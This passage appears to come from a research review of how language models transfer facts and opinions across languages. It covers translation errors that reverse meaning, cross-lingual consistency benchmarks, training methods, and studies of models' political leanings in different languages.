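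The Arabic half of the training text was machine-translated from English web pages, though the researchers made sure that no page appeared in both languages. The score was still low, so training on translated text evidently doesn't guarantee that a fact learned in one language will reach the other. The score was similarly low for Russian, where the text was native.

Two standard remedies made little difference. Replacing random words with their translations gave a score of 2.2% at best, and training the model to form similar representations of matching passages gave 2.5%. Differences this small could be noise. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, report better results from a similar word-replacement method, but they were trying to improve performance on tasks that need scientific or everyday knowledge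 rather than recall of one invented fact.

### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in many ways, including script, grammar and vocabulary. To find out which differences matter, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. They made the second copy by adding 65,536, the size of the vocabulary, to each token's number. If "honey" were token 500 in one copy, it would be token 66,036 in the other. The model received no direct indication that the two tokens meant the same thing.

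The score was −2.6% for the smaller model and −1.5% for the larger one, neither distinguishable from zero. Using the same documents in both copies didn't help. The models arranged the tokens of each copy in a similar internal pattern, and a simple transformation could recover much of the correspondence between them, but the models didn't connect the matching tokens.

The researchers then made the two tokens in each matching pair share part of their embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts with when it processes tokens.

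| Part of the embedding shared | Equivalence score |
|---|---|
| None | −2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

Fully sharing only the most frequent 2% of tokens gave a score of 59.9%. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that could change independently, the score was 78.6%, because some of those embeddings diverged during training.

This suggests that Turkish may benefit more from English than Arabic does, since Turkish uses the Latin alphabet and shares more tokens with English. The benefit could still be small. When Gaber and colleagues replaced only Arabic words with an exact one-token match in English, the score was 1.6%. Sharing the same set of tokens between the two copies of English gave 51.7%, so differences between real languages must matter too.

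### Replacing Arabic words with English ones

The most effective remedy was word-wise translation, which replaces each Arabic word with an English one but keeps the Arabic grammar and word order. For example, one sentence became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". If two Arabic words have the same English translation, the system adds a number to one of them, as in "dog1", so that a program can turn the text back into ordinary Arabic. This shouldn't cause polarity flips, because the model learns the result as a form of Arabic, not as an English translation.

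The table shows the equivalence scores for English and Arabic with and without word-wise translation.

| Model | Ordinary Arabic, line | Word-wise, line | Ordinary Arabic, curve | Word-wise, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million parameters | 0.9% | 12.6% | 0.15% | 0.49% |
| 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 12.5% | 0.09% | 0.28% |

For Russian, the linear score rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. The improvement depended on matching the words' meanings. The Arabic score was only 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary and −0.3% with the Arabic words spelled in Latin letters.

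Even with this remedy, most of what a model learns about a fact stays in one language. For learning a fact in English, an exposure in the converted Arabic was worth 17.9% of an English one. Transfer from English to Arabic, the direction needed to correct a flipped Arabic page, was weaker, with an English exposure worth only 7.3% of an Arabic one. The converted text also needed about 30% more tokens, so the model takes more compute to run.

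### When a model connects its languages

Other experiments have produced much stronger transfer. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained tiny models, typically with about 2 million parameters, on artificial languages. Sentences built from templates gave the cities and years of people's births and deaths. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The models recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language in which they had learned them, but between 40% and 100% in the other language.

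The models diverged early in training. In those that later transferred facts poorly, sentences in the same language had similar internal representations even when they stated different facts. In those that transferred well, sentences stating the same fact had similar representations in both languages. The researchers measured this with a unification score:

unification = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

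X and Y are the model's representations of the same fact in the two languages, and sim is their average cosine similarity. A score near 1 means the model's representations of a fact are almost as similar across languages as within one language. This score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages.

Blum and colleagues argue that two properties of the training data push representations apart:

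- **Informativeness** is how much the language helps predict the content. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so recognising Spanish helps a model guess someone's birthplace before it has learned anything about that person.
- **Extractability** is how easily a model can recognise the language. Greek is easy because it has its own alphabet, while Spanish and Italian look more alike.

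They tested the first by adding new facts in two ways. One version made each city and year equally common in both languages. The other used the same facts to make the existing differences larger, and transfer was consistently worse. To test the second, they made models process text one character at a time. Transfer was better when both languages were in lower case than when one was in capitals, which revealed the language. Neither training for ten times as long nor using ten times as many facts helped.

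Parallel text improved transfer too. A model trained with 30% of the facts in both languages eventually transferred perfectly, while one trained with 8% did not. Blum and colleagues explain that stating the same facts in both languages makes the language a less useful clue to the content. Howe and Wingate found that artificial parallel text can fail to help, even when a model learns it easily. The results may differ partly because the names, cities and years were identical in Blum and colleagues' languages, so the languages were already partly connected. Gaber and colleagues removed that connection by changing the script of the names.

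Machine translation should therefore have two opposing effects. Most translated pages repeat facts that also exist in the original language, which should encourage a model to share facts between languages. A polarity flip should discourage sharing, because the answer then depends on the language. Since flips are rare, the first effect should be much larger across the whole collection, but we can infer little from this about any one flipped fact.

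### Frequency and transfer in a larger model

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied transfer between languages in OLMo-7B, an open model trained mostly on English. Its developers published the training data and intermediate versions, so the researchers could follow what the model learned over 400,000 training steps. They asked the model about 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that contained both parts of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris".

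Frequency explained most of the results. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and hardly improved afterwards. Accuracy in every other language stayed lower.

The model also recalled some facts that were rare in the language of the question. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. The model recalled 373 facts below the threshold in Turkish, 209 in Arabic and only seven in English. The researchers attribute most of the non-English cases to transfer from English. In support of this, the model's representations of a fact in English and in the other language were more similar for these cases than for rare facts it got wrong.

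These counts probably overstate transfer. Many of the facts were about continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so a model can often guess correctly. Transfer covered more kinds of fact in languages with the Latin alphabet, where names are often similar, as with the Turkish "Bulgaristan" for Bulgaria. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, most transfer occurred within the first 20,000 training steps.

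The frequency counts also include denials, so a page with the sentence "Paris is not the capital of France" adds as much to the count as one with "Paris is the capital of France." The study therefore shows that repetition helps a model connect France with Paris, but it doesn't show how the model learns whether a sentence about them is affirmative or negative.

Liu and colleagues didn't change the training data, so they couldn't prove that the rare facts came from English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by removing chosen facts from a collection of Persian text, then continuing to train a model that had learned from English on what remained. Under the strictest removal, a large majority of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. Removing only the sentences that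 mentioned both parts of a fact wasn't enough, because the model could still pick up hints from the surrounding text. Transfer looked much better when the wrong answers were easy to rule out.

Facts about Persian subjects hardly transferred. They were far rarer in the English text than other facts, which suggests that English pages protect least against errors about local subjects. For example, if a translation reverses the meaning of a review of a small Turkish clinic, there may be no English page about the clinic to counter the error.

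### Ten flipped sentences against a thousand correct ones

Gaber and colleagues' scores allow a rough comparison between correct English statements and flipped Arabic ones. Suppose a model's training data contains 1,000 correct English statements of a safety warning, 10 flipped Arabic versions and no correct Arabic ones. At a score of 0.9%, the English statements count as 1,000 × 0.009 = 9 Arabic ones, slightly fewer than the 10 flipped versions. At 5.9%, they count as 59, far more than the flipped versions.

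| Estimate | Value of 1,000 English statements, in Arabic statements | English statements needed to match 10 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, line (0.9%) | 9 | 1,100 |
| Larger model, line (5.9%) | 59 | 170 |
| Smaller model, curve (0.15%) | 1.5 | 6,700 |
| Larger model, curve (0.09%) | 0.9 | 11,000 |

The result depends on the choice of estimate, and the confidence interval for the smaller model's linear score ranges from no value at all to 74 Arabic statements.

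Even with a precise score, the sum would only be illustrative. It weights every exposure equally, but models learn more from the first few than from later ones. On the fitted line for English, 10 native exposures raise accuracy by only half a percentage point, but the true gain could be much larger. The sum also assumes that a correct statement cancels a false one. Gaber and colleagues never gave a model contradictory facts, and they tested simple facts about invented things, not warnings that a missing "not" could reverse.

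Correct Arabic pages would matter far more than English ones. If the collection also contained 50 correct Arabic statements, they would outnumber the reversed ones by five to one. Transfer from English is therefore most likely to determine which version the model learns when correct Arabic pages are scarce.

### Teaching different answers in different languages

In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) taught models contradictory facts in different languages. They invented 100 questions about the future, each with two conflicting answers. For example, a model might learn in English that people in 2048 track their health with "genetic analytics", but in Tamil that they use "wearable health monitors". The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on these conflicting answers, pairing each of ten languages that are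 common online with each of seven that are rare. They then asked the questions in other languages.

The models usually gave the answer they had learned in the more common language. When English conflicted with Turkmen, GPT-4o-mini followed the English version in 70.2% of cases on average, and in 90% when the questions were in Danish. If the more common language always received the original answer, as in the researchers' example, part of this preference could be for the original answers rather than the language. Some answers treated as conflicting were also nearly the same, such as "augmented reality glasses" and "augmented reality headsets".

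The result suggests that an error in English would spread further than the same error in Turkmen. A reversed claim about a little-known subject in text translated into English could therefore influence answers in many languages. But an average across languages doesn't show whether a model asked in Turkmen would still give the answer it learned from Turkmen text, as it must for the contradiction to last.

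Wang and colleagues also taught GPT-4o-mini facts in one language at a time. After training in English, it answered 97% of the questions correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu. In another test, they trained it on false answers to easy questions, for example that water turns into steam in a freezer. After one pass, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 40% in English and from 84% to about 5% in Turkmen. A model may be easier to mislead in a language it knows less well.

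False facts learned in one language can also make a model answer correctly less often in another, without making it switch to the false answer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models on English texts that contained false answers to 52 questions, then asked the questions in English and Russian. As training continued, the models gave fewer correct answers in both languages. They increasingly gave the false answer in English, but in Russian more of their answers were ambiguous. An English text whose meaning was reversed by a translation error might make a model less certain in Turkish without making it say the opposite.

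These experiments all changed what a model had learned, but a chatbot that searches the web can also contradict itself because of the pages it finds. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models documents in different languages that disagreed about a fact, and the answers strongly favoured the document in the language of the question. A Turkish page that reverses the warning could therefore mislead people who ask a chatbot in Turkish, even if the model had learned only the correct version.

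### How far these results apply to commercial models

The best commercial models seem to transfer facts much better than Gaber and colleagues' models did. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asked models about Britain and the United States in English and four Nigerian languages (Pidgin, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 28 to 32 percentage points lower than in English, losing roughly two thirds of their correct answers. Mistral Large 3 is a large model, so size alone doesn't guarantee good transfer.

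These results don't show that a commercial model learns more from one English exposure. The models could have learned some of the facts from Nigerian-language text, and their developers continue training them after pretraining, the only stage that Gaber and colleagues studied. Repetition could also explain much of the success. Even at a score of 0.09%, a million English statements of a famous British fact would teach a model as much as 900 in Yoruba, close to the 1,000 exposures at which learning levelled off in Gaber and colleagues' experiment. At that score, 1,000 English statements of an obscure fact would teach it less than one in Yoruba.

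## How consistent are models' factual answers across languages?

Models often answer a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. On questions about facts from a single language's Wikipedia, even a leading model of 2025 lost about a quarter of its correct answers when researchers translated the questions. Most of these failures seem to come from uncertainty or trouble with names. A translation error that reverses meaning should instead make a model affirm in one language what it denies in another, but most consistency tests don't check for this.

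### Accuracy and consistency

Cross-lingual consistency is how often a model's answers to the same question match across languages, whether or not they are correct. The table shows two invented models that are equally accurate but not equally consistent.

| Question | Correct answer | Model A, English | Model A, Turkish | Model B, English | Model B, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is honey safe for babies under one? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
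| Is Ankara the capital of Turkey? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do people use only a tenth of their brains? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Accuracy** | | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose two models answer the same four questions in two languages. Model A gives the same answer in both languages every time, so its consistency is 100%, even though two of its answers are wrong. Model B's answers never match across the two languages, so its consistency is 0%. Many researchers count only the questions that a model answers correctly in both languages, which gives A 50% and B 0%. That measure mixes consistency with accuracy, because a model that gets few answers right scores low however consistent it is.

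Qi, Fernández and Bisazza tried to separate the two in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023). They selected about 6,700 questions in 17 languages and 3,000 in 53 languages, each with a list of possible answers. Their measure, RankC, compares how a model ranks the same *M* answers in two languages:

P@*j* = (answers that are in both top-*j* lists) / *j*

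RankC = Σ *w*ⱼ × P@*j*, where *w*ⱼ = e^(*M*−*j*) / Σ e^(*M*−*k*)

The weights fall quickly, so agreement on the top answer matters most. With three possible answers, they are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A model might rank Ankara, Istanbul and Izmir in that order in English but put Istanbul above Ankara in Turkish. The top answers then differ, but the top two and top three contain the same cities, so RankC is 0.33.

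Researchers were still using RankC in 2026, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*. RankC is badly suited to yes-or-no questions because the full ranked lists in both languages always contain the same two answers. A model that ranks "yes" first in English and "no" first in Turkish therefore still scores 0.27.

A model can answer the same question differently in two languages because it hasn't learned the fact in one of them, fails to recognise or produce a name, or gives the opposite answer in one. Translation errors that reverse meaning should produce opposite answers, but a low consistency score doesn't distinguish these from the other two failures.

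### Facts from a single Wikipedia

*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested models on facts they had probably learned in only one language. The facts came from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions. Gemini wrote a question and answer about each article, and people checked these and their translations. This produced 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. A typical subject is Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German, who has an article only in the German edition.

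The table shows how often each model was right in both the original language and the language of the translated question. The transfer score covers only questions that the model answered correctly in the original language. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from a later report by Goldman and Shaham (2025), in *ECLeKTic*.

| Model | Right in both languages | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 77.0% |
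| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

The models often had the information but didn't use it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from raised its transfer score from 62.3% to 70.0%, and giving it the article's title raised the score to 75.8%. It scored 96.0% when it could read the relevant text in the original language, so misunderstanding the question rarely caused its failures. A shared alphabet also helped. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese.

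The absence of a Wikipedia article doesn't prove that a model never saw the fact in that language. To rule out such exposure, Oji and colleagues removed facts from Persian training text. They measured a transfer score of 39.9% from English, where the floor was 26%. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of facts and questions. On *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), which covers subjects such as music, films and sport, Qwen 2.5 7B had a transfer score of 74.7%, three times its score on ECLeKTic.

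The transfer score also drops when a model's answers vary by chance, even if the language makes no difference. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, in any language. Its transfer score is only 60%, because it will get 40% of the questions wrong the second time, even if they are asked in the same language.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, corrected for this by asking each question ten times in each language. They then fitted a line through the origin:

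share correct in the other language = *m* × share correct in the original language

They measure transfer by the slope *m*, which is 1 for the imaginary model above. On ECLeKTic, the larger of two open models from OpenAI had a transfer score of 61%, compared with 53.5% for the smaller one, but *m* was about 0.82 for both. The larger model knew more facts but was no better at using them in other languages.

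The researchers tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models were clearly better at transfer on two tests of reasoning, with the median *m* rising from 0.90 to 0.97 on one and from 0.75 to 0.93 on the other. The researchers found no such trend on ECLeKTic. However, the estimates of *m* are imprecise, and models released since the study may do better.

### Scattered answers and stable ones

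A model's wrong answer in Turkish could be a guess or a stable false belief. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by collecting ten answers to each question in each language. Averaging the answers should bring the two languages closer together if the Turkish answers scatter around the English one, but should make the difference clearer if the model has a different belief in Turkish.

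One question asks when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi but was often wrong in Hebrew. With its normal settings, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years, which suggests it had learned the date only approximately. With randomness turned off, it answered 1986 every time, so a model can give the same answer repeatedly even when its confidence in that answer is low.

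Piratla and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5, and estimate that the two languages' answers converged for about 90% of questions on ECLeKTic and 95% on a multiple-choice test that mixed languages within each question. They conclude that switching languages mostly lowers a model's confidence rather than changing its underlying answer.

The ECLeKTic estimate could easily miss a polarity flip. The researchers compared the original language with an average over the other eleven, so a stable false answer in just one language would have had little effect. They also compared answers as vectors, which tend to be similar for a statement and its negation.

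Piratla and colleagues ask whether models' answers are more scattered because training pages in different languages contradict each other, but they didn't test this. If so, a moderate number of flipped Turkish pages might make a model less certain about honey without making it call honey safe.

### Trouble with names

Names cause much of the inconsistency. When Piratla and colleagues translated ECLeKTic questions but left the names in the original language, two Gemini models recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy they had lost when the whole question was translated.

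Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, examined this in 12 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used 2,619 facts in 17 languages, such as the capital of France. For each pair of languages, they tested how well a model could translate the names in the question and the answer, then compared this with its consistency:

consistency = facts recalled correctly in both languages / facts recalled correctly in at least one

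Across the 136 language pairs, consistency and accuracy in translating the name in the question had a correlation above 0.7 for every model. Putting that name into the prompt in English substantially improved both the accuracy and the consistency of the answers. This improvement is better evidence than the correlation that translating the name affects consistency, since a model that has seen little Greek will probably be bad at both translating names and answering consistently.

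This measure leaves out any fact that a model gets wrong in both languages, so it can't detect when the model gives the same wrong answer in both. It also requires the exact expected name, so a correct answer with an unusual spelling counts as a failure.

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) tested how changing only the language of a name affects a model's predictions. They took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced "Paris" with its name in each of 52 other languages, and checked whether the model's most likely next words stayed the same, regardless of whether those words were correct.

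Models' predictions changed more for names in non-Latin scripts, though the script mattered less for models with separate encoders and decoders. Larger models were generally not much more consistent. Training on text that switches between languages, or explicitly training a model to match words across languages, improved consistency more than ordinary parallel text. A model that predicts a different word when "Paris" is written in Arabic may not have connected the two names, and hasn't necessarily learned anything false from Arabic pages.

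### Training models to be consistent

Developers can also train models directly for consistency. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this, using a new set of 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. The questions cover facts such as where someone was born, and each has three wrong options of the same type as the right one.

Before any extra training, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 54.2% of questions correctly in the nine languages with the most text and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. It answered only 5.3% of questions correctly in every one of the 12 languages, but if its errors were independent across languages and all questions were equally difficult, that figure would be about 0.03%. Even this fairly small model is therefore far from having 12 unrelated sets of facts.

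The researchers compared four methods:

- **Supervised training** teaches the correct answer in each language separately.
- **DCO** trains a model to give the options similar probabilities in different languages.
- **CM-Align** uses the model's behaviour in English as a guide for the other languages.
- **GRPO** rewards a model for each correct answer, with a bonus if it is right in all 12 languages. Questions on which the languages disagree have the most influence on training.

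The table shows the change in percentage points after training. The accuracy figures cover the nine languages with the most text. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models wrote the answer instead of choosing one.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Right in all 12 languages | RankC | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, supervised | +4.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| OLMo 2, DCO | +0.9 | +4.7 | +5.9 | +6.3 |
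| OLMo 2, CM-Align | +3.1 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +11.8 |
| OLMo 2, GRPO | +2.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, supervised | +6.9 | +3.4 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, DCO | +5.2 | +6.5 | +5.9 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.6 | +1.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, GRPO | +5.2 | +2.4 | +1.6 | +9.4 |

Accuracy and consistency were only loosely connected in OLMo 2. Supervised training made it more accurate but slightly less consistent, while DCO improved consistency much more than accuracy. The best method for written answers also depended on the model. Following English worked best for OLMo 2, which learned mostly from English, and GRPO worked best for the more multilingual Qwen. Further pretraining on parallel text before these methods slightly improved OLMo 2's consistency but lowered Qwen's scores on most tests.

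Training a model to answer more consistently across languages can also make it more consistently wrong. DCO raised the share of questions on which OLMo 2 gave the same wrong answer in all 12 languages from 1.5% to 4.1%. If a model had learned a reversed claim from Turkish pages, this kind of training might correct the claim or spread it to other languages. Using English as the guide would probably correct the Turkish error, but it would do little to correct claims that were reversed in translation into English.

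### When sources disagree

Models' preference for sources in the language of the question can also make their answers inconsistent. Ki and colleagues measured this preference with WALDO, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions that pairs an English Wikipedia article with one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They used only questions about facts newer than a model's training data, and only those the model couldn't answer without the articles.

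When the fact was missing from the English article, the five commercial models used the other article almost equally well whichever language the question was in. The three small open models were 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to find the answer when the question was in English. The researchers then had a language model insert a conflicting version of the fact into the English article. With this change, all eight models favored the article in the language of the question, with an average difference of 55.7 points.

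The preference remained when the researchers swapped the two versions of the fact. GPT-5.5 gave the English article's answer to 76.5% of the questions in English but to 20.4% of the same questions in the other languages.

Further training almost eliminated the preference in the open models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the difference fell from 63.0 points to 1.5. But the researchers trained the models towards the version they knew to be original. A developer would rarely know which of two honey pages was right, and it would usually be better for a chatbot to report that the pages disagree.

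The inserted conflicts changed names, numbers, dates and places. Ki and colleagues excluded simple negation, such as changing "is" to "is not", from WALDO.

In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on CLEAR, a benchmark in ten languages. One part has 898 questions with a name as the answer. The other has 1,000 true-or-false questions that need some reasoning, from a collection whose best-known example is whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models answered first without any sources and then with passages that supported or contradicted the right answer.

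A single false passage in the language of the question usually changed a correct answer. On average, the models kept the right name in 13.4% of cases and the right true-or-false answer in 28.4%. They were told to answer from the passage, which would have made them easier to mislead.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the models a true passage in one language and a false one in another. The paper labels these results inconsistently, but its text implies that the language of the question mattered even when a model could already answer correctly in both languages. On such true-or-false questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 77.0% of the time when the question was in the language of the true passage and 53.5% when it was in the language of the false one. The preference that Ki and colleagues found with names and dates therefore seems to extend to affirming and denying a claim.

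### Few tests ask for a yes or a no

Nearly all these benchmarks count not knowing a fact as a failure. Bajpai and colleagues' graders labelled wrong answers and "I don't know" separately, but their accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two. The benchmarks differ more in how they handle names and opposite claims.

| Test | What the model must do | Accepts other forms of a correct name? | Asks it to affirm or deny? |
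|---|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | Give a short answer | Yes | Rarely, if ever |
| Liu and colleagues | Complete a fact | No | No |
| Ai and colleagues | Predict the next words | No | No |
| PolyFact | Choose from four options | The options supply the names | No |
| WALDO | Answer from two articles | Yes | Rarely, if ever |
| CLEAR, names | Name a person, place or thing | Yes | No |
| CLEAR, true or false | Judge a claim | Not relevant | Yes |

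Different forms of a name can noticeably affect a score. When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a language model judge, measured accuracy changed by an average of 3.5 points in English and 8.1 in Icelandic.

Questions that ask for a name are also a poor way to find translation errors that reverse meaning. A page that wrongly says Ankara is not the capital of Turkey doesn't suggest another capital. A model that learned from it might become less sure of Ankara, but nobody could distinguish this from ordinary ignorance.

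The true-or-false part of CLEAR could reveal opposite answers across languages, but Zhao and colleagues report accuracy in each language, not how often a model gave opposite answers. Without any sources, GPT-4o-mini answered 74.1% of the questions correctly in English and 68.1% in Turkish. If it always answered "true" or "false", it must have given opposite answers to at least 6% of the questions, and could have done so for as many as 57.8% if it never got the same question wrong in both languages.

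Even an exact count of contradictions between languages would include many guesses. A model that knows nothing about a subject and guesses independently in each language will contradict itself on half of all true-or-false questions. Zhao and colleagues asked each question three times and used the most common answer, but they kept the wording the same and allowed almost no randomness. The same answer three times could therefore still be a guess, as with the date of Kreeda Bharti. A better test would also reword the questions and check that none had lost a "not" in translation.

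## Do models express different opinions in different languages, and why?

Language models often express different opinions in different languages, but researchers disagree about how much. One study of 16 languages found that the prompting language mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, while another found hardly any differences among five Western European languages. The best-supported explanation for the differences is that people publish different opinions in different languages, and that some governments control much of what gets published. Reversed translations could contribute, but they don't explain the observed pattern well.

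### Where a model's neutral text falls

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, measured models' opinions without asking models for them. They had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport, in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten in response to a neutral request. One supporting prompt asked for a news article "supporting environmental policies", while the opposing and neutral prompts used words such as "against" and "regarding", respectively.

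The researchers converted each passage into a vector, then trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for the position from those against it. The classifier gave each neutral passage a score:

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−*x*·*β*)) − 1

Here *x* is the passage's vector and *β* is the weights the classifier learned. A score near 1 means the passage resembles the model's own case for the position, and a score near −1 means it resembles the case against. The neutral point is the average score of the ten neutral passages. If a model's neutral articles on immigration averaged 0.1 in English and 0.4 in Thai, the Thai articles would be closer to the model's case in favour.

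Amayuelas and colleagues then divided the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ, among its possible sources. They call variance systematic if it depends on the language, topic or model.

| Source | Share of systematic variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including its combination with topic | 62% | about 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | about 3.1% |
| Model | 12% | about 1.4% |
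| Differences among the ten passages in a set | – | 88% |

Language therefore mattered much more than the choice of model, but both mattered far less than differences among passages one model wrote in one language on one topic. The ten passages in each set came from ten differently worded prompts. Turning off randomness hardly changed the result in the five models the researchers retested, so they attribute the 88% to the prompts' wording. They couldn't identify which features of the wording were responsible. The type of text, the aspect of the topic and the word expressing the stance together explained only 6% of this variation.

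Nearly all the effect of language depended on the topic. The average lean of each language across all 14 topics accounted for 1% of the total variance, so no language was consistently more conservative or more progressive. Language made the most difference on democracy and gender and the least on renewable energy.

The pattern was also similar in models from nine developers in five countries. Each model's results had a mean correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other ten. Similar training text could explain this, but so could the translated prompts, which were the same for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the 1,770 short phrases that made up the prompts in the other 15 languages. Another model checked the translations and flagged possible polarity problems in 29 of the 225 words that expressed a stance. Nobody has yet finished checking by hand how many of these are real errors.

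The researchers estimated the effect of word choice by comparing neutral prompts that used different synonyms. Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Differences in wording introduced by translation could therefore explain part of the language effect, but they would have to matter considerably more than these synonyms did to explain all of it.

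The neutral point can shift even when the neutral text hasn't changed. Suppose a model writes equally balanced articles about immigration in English and Thai, but its anti-immigration articles are milder in Thai. The balanced Thai articles would then be closer to the anti-immigration ones, and the neutral point would move. The scores also matched human judgments only moderately. For individual passages, they correlated with readers' ratings at about 0.34, while two readers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.64. The scores matched readers' ratings better when averaged by topic.

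### Agreeing or disagreeing with political statements

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) asked models directly whether they agreed with 239 political statements from voting advice applications, websites that help people find the party closest to their views. The researchers used German, English, French, Spanish and Italian versions of the statements and varied the wording of the instructions. They started with 15 models but analysed only the six that passed at least half of a set of tests for stable answers.

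Overall, the models' answers were not significantly further left or right in any other language than in English. There were a few differences on particular issues. For example, the models supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Differences between models were much more common than differences between languages.

These results don't prove that the models had the same opinions in every language. Some issues had few statements (migration had only 16), so the tests could have missed modest differences. Averages can also hide reversals that cancel each other out, as with sentiment.

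A model might give similar answers in different languages because opinions transfer between them, or because it learned similar opinions separately in each one. To find out, Weeber and colleagues trained left-wing and right-wing versions of two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on English statements from party manifestos. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt and makes the preferred one relatively more probable.

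Preference training in English generally moved the models' opinions in the intended direction in all five languages. The right-wing version of Llama showed a few differences between languages, mainly on the welfare state. This is good evidence that preference training in English can change opinions in related languages. It doesn't show that a model would be unaffected by a large amount of Italian pretraining text with a different point of view.

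### How both results could be right

The two studies agree more than their main conclusions suggest. Both found little overall lean in any language and larger differences on particular topics. The 62% in Amayuelas and colleagues' study is a share of the systematic variance, and it amounts to only about 7% of all the variation in their scores.

The choice of languages probably matters too. Weeber and colleagues compared five closely related languages with a lot of text online, while the other study included Arabic, Thai and Swahili. Weeber and colleagues also excluded nine models with unstable answers. Models whose answers change easily when a prompt is reworded may also answer differently when it is translated, so excluding them could have removed some of the differences between languages.

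The tasks also differed, and a model can write a more sympathetic article about immigration in one language without changing its answer to a yes-or-no question. In addition, the statements about parties' policies were complete sentences that already existed in all five languages, whereas Amayuelas and colleagues assembled their prompts from short translated phrases.

But similarity between languages can't be the whole explanation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) found that models' political positions differed substantially among English, Spanish and French. The study used the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales, each running from −10 to 10. The table shows how far each model's position moved from English to French. Negative numbers mean a move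 to the left on the economic scale or towards personal freedom on the social one.

| Model | Economic scale | Social scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.8 | +4.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Mistral Large | −1.3 | −2.0 |

GPT-3.5 moved sharply to the right and towards authority in French, while the newer models mostly moved the other way. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, though some of those models had almost equal scores. Most of the clearest shifts also appeared when the researchers used an independent translation of the questionnaire.

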